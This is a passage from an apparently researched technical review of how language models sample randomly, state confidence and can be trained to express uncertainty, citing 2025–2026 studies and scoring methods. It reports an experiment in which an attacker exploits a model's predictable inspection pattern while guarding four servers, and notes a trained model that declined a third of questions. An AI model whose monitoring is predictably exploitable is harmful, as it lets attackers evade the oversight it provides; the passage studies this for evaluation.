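| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |

All three models' token probabilities had a larger error than the 0.363 from treating every answer as equally likely. But errors on a survey can come either from a poor estimate of what Democrats think or from a failure to sample from a good estimate. To separate the two, Meister and colleagues gave the models a biased coin's probability of heads in the prompt. The token probabilities were still far from the given probability, while the lists and stated percentages were close to it.

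Jang and colleagues tested known distributions in more detail. They gave GPT-4o a few options with their probabilities and asked for one draw, in 200 separate calls per target:

| Target probabilities | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| 70%, 30% | 100%, 0% |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 98%, 2%, 1% |
| 50%, 0%, 0%, 0%, 50% | 100%, 0%, 0%, 0%, 0% |
| 40%, 30%, 15%, 10%, 5% | 100%, 0%, 0%, 0%, 0% |

GPT-4o also gave the same answer every time for a fifth target, another 70/30 split. The instruction did affect its answer. When Jang and colleagues swapped the probabilities of A and B, GPT-4o switched from always answering A to always answering B. It seems to have used the distribution to pick a single answer.

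The same problem occurred with requests for a random number. GPT-4o gave 42 in 78% of calls for a whole number from 1 to 100, and 7 in 97% of calls for one from 1 to 10. When the prompt ruled out 42, it gave 37 in 52% of calls.

Changing the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the token probabilities before one is sampled, can't fix this. For the 70/30 target, GPT-4o's favoured answer was about 2.5 million times as likely as the other, a difference of 14.75 in natural logarithms. The temperature divides that difference, so reducing it to ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, would require a temperature of about 17. OpenAI's interface allows at most 2, and even then the less likely answer would come up less than once in a thousand calls.

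Rewording the prompt hardly helped either. On a second set of five targets, the plain request had an average error of 0.52. Jang and colleagues tried seven changes, including telling GPT-4o about its bias, showing it 20 correctly distributed examples and asking it to reason step by step. None brought the average error below 0.43. Stated probabilities did as well as lists, with an average error of 0.03, but this was easy because the prompt already contained them.

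The gap is smaller for coin flips. *Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4.1 nano, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5 72B on 101 coins with different biases. Llama was good at judging whether 100 computer-generated flips could have come from a given coin, but its own flips did not match the coin it was imitating. When the prompt gave only the probability of a 1, the share of 1s was off by about 25 percentage points on average. Giving the probabilities of both outcomes halved the error. The best wording differed between models, and longer reasoning did not consistently help.

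Xiao and colleagues reduced the error further by changing the task. A computer flips a fair coin, and the model decides whether to accept the result. To imitate a coin with a 20% chance of a 1, the model should accept every 0 and a quarter of the 1s, so that one in five accepted results is a 1. The model still has to choose randomly, but only when the flip is a 1. Llama's error, averaged over four wordings, fell from about 20 percentage points to 6.

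### Tests of newer models

Jang and colleagues repeated their tests on five other models, with 200 separate calls per target:

| Model | Favourite number from 1 to 100 | Share of calls | Average error on five targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 0.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 0.47 |

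When the same models wrote lists of 20 values, none had an error above 0.05 on any target. GPT-5.4 was clearly the best at separate draws, but its error was still far larger than chance would explain.

A broader test suggests that newer models are not reliably better. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam et al., 2026) contains 448 problems that each call for one random outcome. Some name a distribution, and others describe a situation, show a short program or ask for a shuffled list. Each model answered each problem 100 times, in separate calls. It passed a problem unless a statistical test gave very strong evidence (p < 0.0001) that its answers came from the wrong distribution.

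Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super did best, passing 33% of the problems. GPT-4o passed 24%, GPT-5.4 passed 15% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 5%, while an ordinary random number generator passed them all. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed every shuffling problem, although no list had more than five items. Reasoning first raised the pass rates of four models by 0 to 3.5 percentage points.

The number of samples tested greatly affected how good a model looked. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 98% of the problems when Abaskohi and colleagues tested two of its answers, 77% with ten and 5% with 100. Each answer was plausible, so the flaw became visible only with enough answers to compare their proportions.

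*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* tested eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found similar failures in practical tasks. Six of the models each wrote 1,000 medical multiple-choice questions, with instructions to put the right answer in positions A to D equally often. GPT-OSS-120B put it at C in 55% of questions and at A in under 5%. When the models wrote descriptions of people whose heights should have had a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, the actual standard deviation was between about 1 and 6 centimetres.

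An opponent can exploit such patterns. In an experiment from *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, a model guards four servers by inspecting one at a time, and its prompt says that each should have an equal chance of inspection. An attacker who knows the model's habits attacks the server it inspects least. If the model did give each server an equal chance, the attacker would succeed 75% of the time. Based on 1,024 calls to each model, the attacker would succeed 97% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

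None of these studies covers the models that developers released in autumn 2026, which may do better.

### The effect of post-training

Much of the problem seems to come from post-training, when developers teach a base model, which only continues text, to follow instructions and give good answers. Jang and colleagues compared three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters before and after this step. The average error rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen 2.5.

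The developers of OLMo-2 released a copy of their model after each stage, so Jang and colleagues could follow the error through the whole process:

| Latest training stage | Average error |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| Imitating example answers | 0.321 |
| Learning which of two answers is preferred | 0.411 |
| Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | 0.442 |

Further training does not always have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder, which started from the Qwen 2.5 base model and trained on trillions more tokens without instructions, had an error of 0.17, slightly lower than the base model's. Jang and colleagues also calculated how instruction tuning had changed each weight in Qwen 2.5, then applied different fractions of that change to the base model. With the same prompt throughout, the error rose steadily from 0.20 with none of the change to 0.46 with all of it, and to 0.52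 when they increased the change by a quarter.

Token probabilities show the same contrast. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Qwen3-8B put 97% of its probability on two digits when asked for a random digit, while its base model gave each digit between 5% and 14%.

A likely reason is that post-training mostly rewards answers one at a time. Like an accuracy test, this favours always giving the best answer over giving several answers in proportion to their probabilities. The evidence doesn't show how much each stage contributes, because each OLMo-2 stage started from the one before. The three base models weren't good samplers either, each having an error above 0.2 on two of the five targets.

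Abaskohi and colleagues report that instruction tuning slightly raised the pass rates of three small models, but this is weak counterevidence because their own scores for the text and code problems seem to show that tuning lowered the rates of two of them. Combining those scores gives a pass rate of 13% for the tuned Qwen3.5 2B, against 17% for its base model, and 7% for the tuned Llama 3.2 1B, against 11%.

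### Why lists have better proportions

A model writing a list can adjust each entry to the ones before it, which it can't do in separate calls. Jang and colleagues tested the effect of this by varying the length of GPT-4o's lists. For a random choice from 1 to 5, the error was 0.60 for a single value, 0.24 for lists of two and zero for lists of five, which are just long enough to include each number once. If the entries were independent draws, a longer list would reduce random error but not bias.

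The order of the entries is further evidence. When GPT-4o wrote ten lists of 20 values for each target, the order was almost the same every time, with rank correlations of about 0.97 or higher. Its lists for a fair coin tended to alternate between heads and tails.

*D-Models and E-Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) examined the token probabilities behind each entry in a model's list. In one task, no number should have had more than a 20% chance of coming next, but models such as Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and DeepSeek V3 typically gave one number a probability above 90% at each step. Their finished lists had roughly the right proportions because the models were following a nearly fixed sequence. Mistral Small, Gemma 2 and GPT-4o spread their probability more widely, though less widely than the target distribution.

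Showing a model its answers from earlier calls has a similar effect. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose each of ten digits almost equally often when the prompt included all its previous choices. But it tended to avoid digits close to the one it had just chosen.

Samples from separate calls are independent but come from the wrong distribution, while lists have roughly the right proportions but their entries aren't independent. Fair scores need independent samples, so they are valid only for the separate calls. GPT-4o's two-entry lists for a fair coin had an error of zero, as they would if each contained one head and one tail. Such a list gets a perfect fair score whichever way the coin lands.

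The unadjusted score still works for a list, because it treats the entries as a complete distribution and doesn't depend on how the model chose them. Suppose an event has a 70% chance. A list with "yes" in 14 of 20 places has an expected Brier score of 0.21, the same as stating 70%. A model that answers "yes" in every separate call averages 0.30. The 0.30 accurately scores the answers a user would receive, but it understates how well the same model can forecast in another format.

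### Letting code make the draw

A user can get independent samples in the right proportions by asking the model for probabilities and having ordinary software draw from them. Jang and colleagues did this with GPT-4o and NumPy, a Python numerical library. With 200 draws for each of five targets, the average error was 0.027. Perfect sampling would give an average error of about 0.04 by chance, so no sampling problem remained.

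An evaluator who only wants a score can apply a proper scoring rule to the stated probabilities without draws. Draws are useful for tasks that require individual outcomes, such as simulating many customers or choosing one server to patrol.

Code can't correct a wrong distribution. Jang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's answers to 100 survey questions with those of real respondents. The usual method is to describe an imaginary person in each call, ask for that person's answer and pool the results. This gave an average error of 0.46, and choosing imaginary people to match the actual respondents did not help. In a smaller test with 50 calls for each pair of person and question, 57% of the pairs produced the same answer every time. Asking once for the percentage of people giving each answer cut the error to 0.22, but the remaining error is in the percentages themselves.

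In this test, stated percentages were not a poor choice even for topics on which the model has little information. On the 25 questions where GPT-4o's percentages were least accurate, their error was 0.34, against 0.49 for the imaginary people.

Small models can also get the written probabilities wrong. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 before training it to sample better. For a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, the model gave "heads" a token probability of 68%. In five of six families of distributions, it correctly named the type and parameters for at least 90% of the targets. But when it wrote out a probability for each outcome, the median error was 0.71. With a model this small, it may be safer to ask for the distribution's type and parameters and calculate the probabilities in code.

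The random number also has to come from outside the model. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to carry out a standard sampling method itself, by picking a random number between 0 and 1 and choosing the option whose range contained it. For the 70/30 target, any number below 0.7 meant the first option. GPT-4o's numbers were all between 0.23 and 0.65, so it chose the first option every time.

Another approach is to have the model write a random-looking string and use it as the source of randomness. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) found that these strings are biased too. Gemini 3.1 Pro used 94 of the 95 printable characters and Claude Opus 4.6 used 68, but every model tested clearly used some characters more often than others.

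Supplying the random number in the prompt works much better. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters used such numbers to choose among ten digits evenly enough to pass a statistical test. Only models with at least 8 billion parameters passed when sampling from a normal distribution.

Letting the model write and run its own sampling code is less dependable. When Gemini models did this, the numbers repeated from call to call, probably because the system running the code used the same random seed each time. The fix was to tell the models to set the seed from the current time, which Gemini 3 Pro did reliably but Gemini 2.5 did not always do. Even then, calls made at almost the same moment could produce biased results. It therefore seems better to draw the samples with the user's own software.

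For simulations that need a separate answer from each imaginary person instead of a single set of percentages, Jang and colleagues randomly changed the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the personal description in each call. This lowered the error from 0.46 to 0.36 without extra calls. Because software picks the changes at random, the calls remain independent, unlike the entries in a list.

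### Answer agreement and stated confidence

For a question with one right answer, the spread of a model's answers can measure its confidence. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) describes the usual calculation, which takes a main answer and several further samples, then finds the share of all these answers, including the main one, that agree with the main answer. If the main answer is "the belt" and eight of nine further samples match it, nine of the ten answers agree, or 90%. The alternative is to ask the model how confident it is.

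Agreement measures how concentrated the model's answers are, and they can be concentrated on a wrong answer. If the model has learned to associate a rattling noise with a worn belt, a hundred calls about a rattling machine will mostly return "the belt", even if the motor has failed. The calls are independent draws from the model's distribution, but they all depend on the same mistaken association. More calls give a better estimate of that distribution but no new information about the machine.

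Suppose that for each question, a model gives one answer 90% of the time, and that answer is right for 80% of the questions. Agreement among its samples will be about 90% on every question, so we can't use it to identify the questions the model gets wrong. A single sampled answer is right between 72% and 74% of the time. Taking the most common of many answers raises this to 80%, but more samples won't raise it further.

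Real models fall between this and a perfect signal. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared agreement with the correctness of the most common answer in twelve combinations of model and benchmark. The correlation was positive every time but never above 0.6. When at least 80% of the samples agreed, the most common answer was still wrong 48% of the time for GPT-4.1 and 50% for its smallest version, GPT-4.1 nano. If only half of the answers with 90% agreement are right, treating that agreement as a 90% probability adds (0.9 − 0.5)², or 0.16, to the expected Brier score compared with stating 50%.

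When a model reasons before answering, agreement among its samples can rise more than their accuracy does. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports tests in which reasoning reduced the number of different answers to open-ended questions to between 43% and 65% of the number without it. Wrong answers also became more concentrated, so an evaluator who compares agreement with and without reasoning may mistake the increase for better knowledge.

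*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Their stated confidence is therefore almost useless for telling good answers from bad ones.

Larger reasoning models vary their stated confidence more, but much of the variation has little to do with whether they are right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) compared stated confidence with whether the answer was correct and with whether the model later committed to the answer or declined to give one. In 14 of 16 tests of reasoning models, stated confidence was more closely related to the later decision. The median effect size, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.25 for the decision and 0.06 for correctness.

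Combining agreement with other signs of confidence has brought little improvement. Althoubi tested voting methods that give more weight to confident samples, in 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark. None was reliably better than counting every sample equally. The weighted and unweighted votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right only 56% of the time. In one model, answers with a higher token probability were more likely to be right when reasoning was off but less likely to be right when it was on.

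These results concern the choice between several answers to one question. Stated confidence could still help to decide which questions a person should check, even if it doesn't help with that choice. Both stated confidence and agreement between answers also depend on choices unrelated to the question. A low temperature makes answers agree more, and Dai and Wang found that changing the confidence scale changes how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. An evaluator therefore can't treat either measure as a probability without first checking how often such answers are right.

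## Can training make a model's samples express its uncertainty?

Language models often repeat one answer no matter how uncertain they are, and a likely cause is that developers reward answers one at a time. In reinforcement learning, a model produces rollouts (complete answers sampled during training), and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. If each rollout's reward doesn't depend on the others, the best policy is to give the same answer every time.

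Suppose repairs of a certain kind are equally likely to take 3, 4 or 8 days, and the reward is minus the squared error. An answer of a days has an expected reward of −(a − 5)² − 4.67, where 5 is the mean and 4.67 the variance. This is highest when a is 5, so a fully trained model always answers "5 days", although no repair takes exactly 5 days. Drawing answers from the true distribution would double the expected penalty, to 9.33.

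For answers in words, a point for each right answer favours the most likely one. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show how training can also favour one of several equally good answers. Under idealized training, the logarithm of the ratio between two answers' probabilities changes at the rate

pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ,

where p is an answer's current probability and a is its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the model's current average. Suppose a grader accepts both "the belt" and "the motor" but not "the wiring", and the model gives these answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The average reward is 0.8, so both accepted answers have an advantage of 0.2. But the first term is 0.10 for the belt and only 0.06 for the motor, so the belt pulls ahead just because it was already more common. Sinha and colleagues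 say that this happens even when rewards are equal. That holds for tied answers that beat some other answer, as here, but if every answer earned the same reward, all advantages would be zero and the equation would give no push.

Their remedy is to divide each reward by the answer's share of the rollouts. In theory, the model then gives each answer in proportion to its average reward. Suppose the belt is at fault in 50% of similar machines, the motor in 30% and the wiring in 20%. Those percentages are also the answers' average rewards for being right, so the model would learn to give the three answers in those proportions. In a test on a grid with four equally good regions, the model settled on one region under ordinary training but covered all four with the corrected reward.

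Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, trace the problem to an objective that penalizes poor solutions but not the absence of good ones. They added a term that spreads probability over each group of sampled solutions according to their rewards. On a set of hard optimization problems, this raised average solution quality from 40.1% to 43.9%. But they aimed to find better solutions, and producing a variety of good solutions is different from accurately expressing uncertainty about a single right answer.

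Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers, doesn't have this flaw. If the answers are the outcomes that occurred, the usual training loss is the logarithmic score, which is strictly proper. But it gives credit only for the exact characters, so "5.1" gets no credit for being close when the outcome was 5.2.

### Credit for improving the group

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning for language models, samples a group of rollouts for each question. It makes rollouts with above-average rewards for the group more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. The group is already an ensemble, so a developer could apply a proper score to it.

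Giving every rollout the group's score does not work. Arabi, Smith and Yadav point out that all the rewards are then equal, so subtracting their average leaves zero for every rollout and the model has no signal to learn from. They tried splitting 256 rollouts into four subgroups and comparing the subgroups' scores, but on most of their training tasks the typical error was the same after training as before.

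Leave-one-out credit gives each rollout its own reward. The developer scores the group, removes one rollout, scores the rest, and credits the removed rollout with the difference. *SetPO* (2026) uses this method to reward variety in a model's reasoning. *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that if the group's score is the average distance between rollouts, the credit is equivalent to a rollout's average distance from the others after GRPO puts the group's rewards on a common scale. Rewarding distance alone would favour absurd answers, so a forecaster's reward also has to depend on the outcome.

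### Distribution-Aware Reward

Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, combined leave-one-out credit with the CRPS. Their method, Distribution-Aware Reward, has four steps:

1. The model makes 12 separate predictions for the same input.
2. The software calculates one unadjusted CRPS for the whole group, with the sign reversed so that higher is better.
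3. It removes each prediction in turn and recalculates the score. The prediction's credit is the full group's score minus the score without it.
4. GRPO uses these credits as rewards.

With predictions of 3, 4 and 8 days and an outcome of 5, the group's CRPS is 0.889. The last two columns show the rewards after GRPO subtracts the group's average:

| Prediction | CRPS without it | Credit | Credit minus average | Squared-error reward minus average |
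|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1.00 | 0.11 | −0.17 | +0.67 |
| 4 days | 1.25 | 0.36 | +0.08 | +3.67 |
| 8 days | 1.25 | 0.36 | +0.08 | −4.33 |

The prediction of 8 days is the furthest from the outcome, but it gets as much credit as 4 and more than 3 because the other two predictions are both too low. The prediction of 3 adds little because 4 is also too low but closer to the outcome. Training with the squared-error reward would make 8 much less likely.

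Park and colleagues tested the method on five tasks with Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. Two tasks were to predict from program code how long a graphics-chip routine runs or how much memory a Python program needs. The others were to predict a property of a molecule from its formula written as text. They compared the method with supervised fine-tuning and with GRPO using a squared-error reward, and averaged 32 samples for each prediction:

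| Task and measure | Supervised | Squared-error reward | Distribution-Aware Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time, rank correlation | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Memory use, rank correlation | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Solubility, error | 0.881 | 0.878 | 0.871 |
| Hydration energy, error | 2.755 | 2.561 | 2.360 |
| Lipophilicity (affinity for fats), error | 0.820 | 0.822 | 0.776 |

All the improvements except the one for solubility were statistically significant. The errors are root mean squared errors, so lower is better. A specialized model that uses the molecules' three-dimensional structure was still clearly more accurate, with errors of 0.788, 1.480 and 0.603.

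Rewarding variety directly did not work as well. Adding a bonus for variance to the squared-error reward left the rank correlation for running time at 0.59, and a bonus for randomness in the model's word choices lowered it to 0.52. Distribution-Aware Reward added less than 0.1% to training time, because GRPO already generates the rollouts.

The method therefore did not reduce accuracy on these tasks. Park and colleagues trained a separate model for each task, so their results don't show whether a model that learns to spread its predictions about molecules would also spread its predictions about repairs.

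### Are the samples spread widely enough?

After rescaling every method's spread to fit the observed errors, Park and colleagues also measured how far the coverage of 90% prediction intervals was from 90%. Averaged over the five tasks, the gap was 0.03 with Distribution-Aware Reward, 0.15 with supervised fine-tuning and 0.42 with the squared-error reward. This is good evidence that the samples spread out more on harder inputs, but the rescaling makes it weaker evidence that their original spread was right.

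The score favours too little spread because it isn't adjusted for the number of samples. By the formula for the best spread under such a score, 12 independent samples of a normally distributed outcome score best when their standard deviation is about 0.85 times the true one. The paper doesn't report this figure, which is calculated from the formula, but Park and colleagues acknowledge that a finite group makes the score slightly conservative about spread. Subtracting the average credit lowers the figure to about 0.84, because the rollout's own effect on the full group's score cancels and only scores of 11 samples remain. GRPO also divides the credits by their standard deviation, an effect that is harder to calculate.

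The fair CRPS would remove the bias caused by the number of samples. Its main weakness is that forecasters can exploit it by choosing their samples, but here the samples are rollouts that the training software draws independently.

The published spreads suggest a much larger problem. If a model's samples express its uncertainty correctly, their standard deviation should be about as large as the typical error of their average. For the molecular tasks, Park and colleagues report these standard deviations before rescaling:

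| Property | Error with Distribution-Aware Reward | Spread, supervised | Spread, squared-error reward | Spread, Distribution-Aware Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solubility | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Hydration energy | 2.36 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Lipophilicity | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

Distribution-Aware Reward kept more spread than the squared-error reward in every case, but its samples were still three to eight times too narrow. A 15% bias can't explain this. One possible reason is that each training input has only one recorded outcome. Once the model can predict that outcome, the CRPS is best when all 12 rollouts equal it, and the model may then be just as confident on new inputs.

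The running-time results suggest the same. Distribution-Aware Reward increased the share of groups with predictions on both sides of the outcome from 37.7% to 53.6%. That share would be 11 in 13, or about 85%, if the 12 predictions in each group and the outcome all came from the same distribution.

This was also the one task on which supervised fine-tuning had a better CRPS (0.307 against 0.339). Park and colleagues attribute the difference to a few difficult cases that the narrower predictions missed badly, and report that the ranking reverses without the worst 2%. Those cases should still count, because a score for uncertainty needs to penalize narrow predictions that miss by a lot.

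These results also don't show whether the learned distributions have the right shape. Park and colleagues included an artificial task with a known, two-peaked distribution, but they evaluated it by prediction error and rank correlation, which don't test shape.

### Rewarding agreement on right answers

For answers in words, *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) trains models to make agreement among samples a better sign of correctness. Its method, Calibration with Semantic Reward, gives each rollout a point if its answer is right. It then adds a second reward based on the share of other rollouts with the same meaning, where a right answer earns that share and a wrong answer earns one minus that share. The weight on the second reward rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training.

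Suppose the belt has failed, and four of eight rollouts name the belt, three the motor and one the wiring. With a weight of 1, each belt answer earns 1 + 3/7 = 1.43. Each motor answer earns 1 − 2/7 = 0.71, and the wiring answer earns 1 because no other rollout repeats it. Training therefore encourages the model to repeat right answers and vary its wrong ones.

Yu and colleagues trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering data set, and tested them on HotpotQA and three data sets not used in training. For comparison, they trained other versions with a reward for correctness alone, and with two methods that teach models to state their confidence. One, RLCR, combines a reward for correctness with a proper score for the stated confidence, as *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) explains. The other, Rewarding Doubt, trains only the stated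 confidence.

The table gives the average calibration error over the four data sets. This is the average gap between confidence and the share of right answers among questions with similar confidence:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.173 | 0.259 | 0.201 |
| Correctness alone | 0.186 | 0.258 | 0.206 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.197 | 0.122 | 0.133 |
| RLCR | 0.163 | 0.199 | 0.184 |
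| Calibration with Semantic Reward | 0.108 | 0.111 | 0.130 |

Calibration with Semantic Reward derived confidence from the semantic entropy of 16 samples, while the two stated-confidence methods took it from a single answer. Rewarding Doubt was nearly as well calibrated on two of the models, but its Mistral version declined to answer 34.5% of the HotpotQA questions.

The skill carried over to the new data sets, though unevenly. Calibration was better than with no training or with the correctness reward alone in all nine combinations of model and new data set. Llama's calibration error fell from 0.295 to 0.098 on HotpotQA but only from 0.119 to 0.110 on NQ-Open, one of the new sets. Average accuracy over the four data sets was at most two percentage points lower than with the correctness reward alone, although on HotpotQA Llama's accuracy was 27% rather than 31%.

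The reward for correctness is essential. When Yu and colleagues used only the agreement reward, Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 19% to about 3% within 2,000 training examples. A model that is usually wrong can earn nearly the full agreement reward by giving a different wrong answer every time.

Even with both parts, the reward is not proper. Suppose the belt is at fault in 60% of similar machines and the motor in 40%. With equal weights, always answering "the belt" gives an expected reward of 1.2, while answering in the right proportions gives 1.04. In general, if an answer is right more than half the time, the expected reward is highest when every sample gives that answer. Yu and colleagues measured better calibration, but fully optimising a model for this reward could make an answer with a 60% chance of being right look certain.

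A small change would give a proper reward. Each rollout could earn a point for being right and lose the fraction of other rollouts that give the same answer. If an answer is right with probability Q and the model gives it with probability P, its expected reward is Q − P, so training would move P toward Q. This reward divides the two-sample score for text among the rollouts. None of the experiments here tested it with real outcomes, but a closely related reward has worked for distributions given in the prompt.

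### Learning to sample a stated distribution

The witness advantage, the method that Arabi, Smith and Yadav propose, uses such a reward to address the failure of instruction-tuned models to sample from probabilities they can describe. If q(x) is the stated probability of answer x, a rollout that gives this answer earns

2 × [q(x) − share of the other rollouts that give x].

Suppose the prompt specifies a coin with a 70% chance of heads, and nine of ten rollouts are heads. For each heads, eight of the other nine rollouts are also heads, so the reward is 2 × (0.7 − 0.889) = −0.38. None of the other rollouts match the single tails, so its reward is 2 × (0.3 − 0) = 0.6. Training makes tails more common until about 70% of rollouts are heads. *MaD-RL* (2026) lists the same difference, without the factor of two, among its rewards for matching a known distribution.

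The count excludes the rollout being scored because every answer matches itself. Including it would make answers look more common than they are and push the model towards fewer different answers. A simpler reward that recorded only whether an answer was too common or too rare, not by how much, worked about as well on most distributions, but not on those with many rare outcomes. With 64 rollouts, it would keep raising the probability of an outcome with a 0.1% target until it reached about 1.1%.

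Arabi, Smith and Yadav trained their 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on 80 distributions from five families, such as biased coins and Poisson distributions. They measured the total variation distance from the target and subtracted the distance that perfect sampling would produce by chance. The median of this excess error fell by 67% for new parameters in four of the trained families (leaving out Zipf distributions) and by 36% for five families that the model had not trained on. These are the results for the new families, with scores on tests of general knowledge (MMLU) and following instructions (IFEval):

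| Method | Excess error | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Supervised training on the probabilities | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Witness advantage | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

Supervised training had a lower excess error on new parameters than the witness advantage (0.094 against 0.161), but it badly damaged the model's other abilities. Sampling was still far from perfect. For a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, the trained model gave heads a probability of 4.1%, down from 67.8% before training.

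The skill carried over better to everyday tasks. Arabi, Smith and Yadav trained the model on draws from urns and on answers to opinion questions, with the proportions in the prompt. On a new task about the book preferences of different groups, the excess error fell by 61% to 72%. When they removed the proportions from the urn and opinion prompts, so that the model had to infer them from context, the excess error still fell by 56% to 69%. This training lowered the model's MMLU score by 2.1 percentage points.

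Training on sampled answers also can't directly reward an answer that does not appear in the group, as *MaD-RL* points out. If all 64 rollouts are "heads", they all earn the same reward, and subtracting the average leaves no signal. This would be a serious obstacle for a model like GPT-4o, which gave the same option in all 200 draws for a 70/30 target.

### Supervised training on random numbers

Supervised training avoids that obstacle because the examples include answers the model would never produce. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters to produce one random number from a named distribution. The training prompts covered 24 families of distributions, and the tests included 12 others.

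One experiment compared two kinds of training target. With hard targets, the model imitates numbers that ordinary software has drawn from the distribution. With soft targets, it learns the probability of every possible next token. For example, if 10, 11 and 20 are equally likely and each digit is a token, the first digit should be 1 with probability two thirds. After a 1, the next digit should be 0 or 1 with equal probability. Soft targets contain more information per example, so training took 189 steps with soft targets and 1,988 with hard targets.

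Baldelli and colleagues measured sampling error as the average distance between the sorted samples and the matching quantiles of the target, relative to the target's width. Both methods reduced this error by a median factor of two to four, on new distribution families as well as on new parameters for the families used in training. The two methods performed about equally well when trained for the same number of steps.

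Some of the skill carried over to requests with no stated distribution, such as naming a random city. With soft targets, the share of distinct answers among 100 samples rose from 11% to 49% for Qwen3 14B and from 6% to 40% for Gemma 3 27B, but fell for the smallest Qwen model and both Llama models. A wider range of answers also doesn't show that a model is better calibrated, because nobody knows the right probability for each city.

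Most models got better at spreading the right answers evenly over four positions when writing multiple-choice questions, but the position error of Llama 3.2 3B rose from 0.07 to 0.19. Soft-target training also made seven of the models less likely to write a question in a usable format.

The training did the clearest harm in arithmetic, where scores on a set of school mathematics problems fell substantially. On a combined measure of five abilities, eight of the 12 models scored highest without the training. GPT-OSS-20B fell from 0.46 to 0.33 with soft targets and to 0.39 with hard ones, while Qwen3 14B rose from 0.68 to 0.72 with either. Each of the five tests had only 100 questions, so the smaller changes may be due to chance. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on short answers without reasoning may have made some models less likely to work through a problem.

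## How can an outsider check each kind of report?

An outsider can test some properties of a forecast before the outcome is known, and others only after many outcomes. The tests depend on the format:

| Stage | Stated probabilities | Quantiles | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the outcome | Do related probabilities fit together? | Do the values rise with the level? | How did the forecaster produce them? |
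| After one outcome | Was a "certain" forecast wrong? | How far off was the outcome? | How far off was the outcome? |
| After many outcomes | Reliability diagram | Coverage counts | Rank histogram |

### Coherence tests

A set of probabilities is coherent if it follows the rules of probability. A forecaster who gives a 40% chance that a repair takes four days or less should give a 60% chance that it takes longer. Suppose she gives 70% instead when someone asks her the second question separately. Her two Brier penalties add up to 0.85 if the repair finishes within four days and 0.25 if it doesn't. Stating 35% and 65% would have given 0.845 and 0.245, both lower. Predd and colleagues proved that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set gets a better score whatever the outcome, under any continuous, strictly proper rule.

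An evaluator can easily test a language model for coherence by asking it related questions in separate calls, without knowing the right answers. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should test and train models on how their answers relate to each other, because many faults don't show up in any single answer. But a coherent forecast can still be useless. For example, a forecaster who gives 50% to every statement and 50% to its opposite never contradicts herself on those pairs.

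The equivalent test for quantiles is whether they cross, meaning that a higher quantile has a lower value. For example, the 90% quantile can't be 8 days if the 75% quantile is 9 days. Sorting the values removes the crossing but doesn't fix the underlying error that may have caused it.

Samples always pass these consistency tests, because the share of samples within four days and the share above four days add up to one, and quantiles calculated from samples never cross. Even ten identical samples of "minus three days" pass. An evaluator can reject impossible values such as a negative number of days, but otherwise has to wait for outcomes or find out where the samples came from.

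### One outcome

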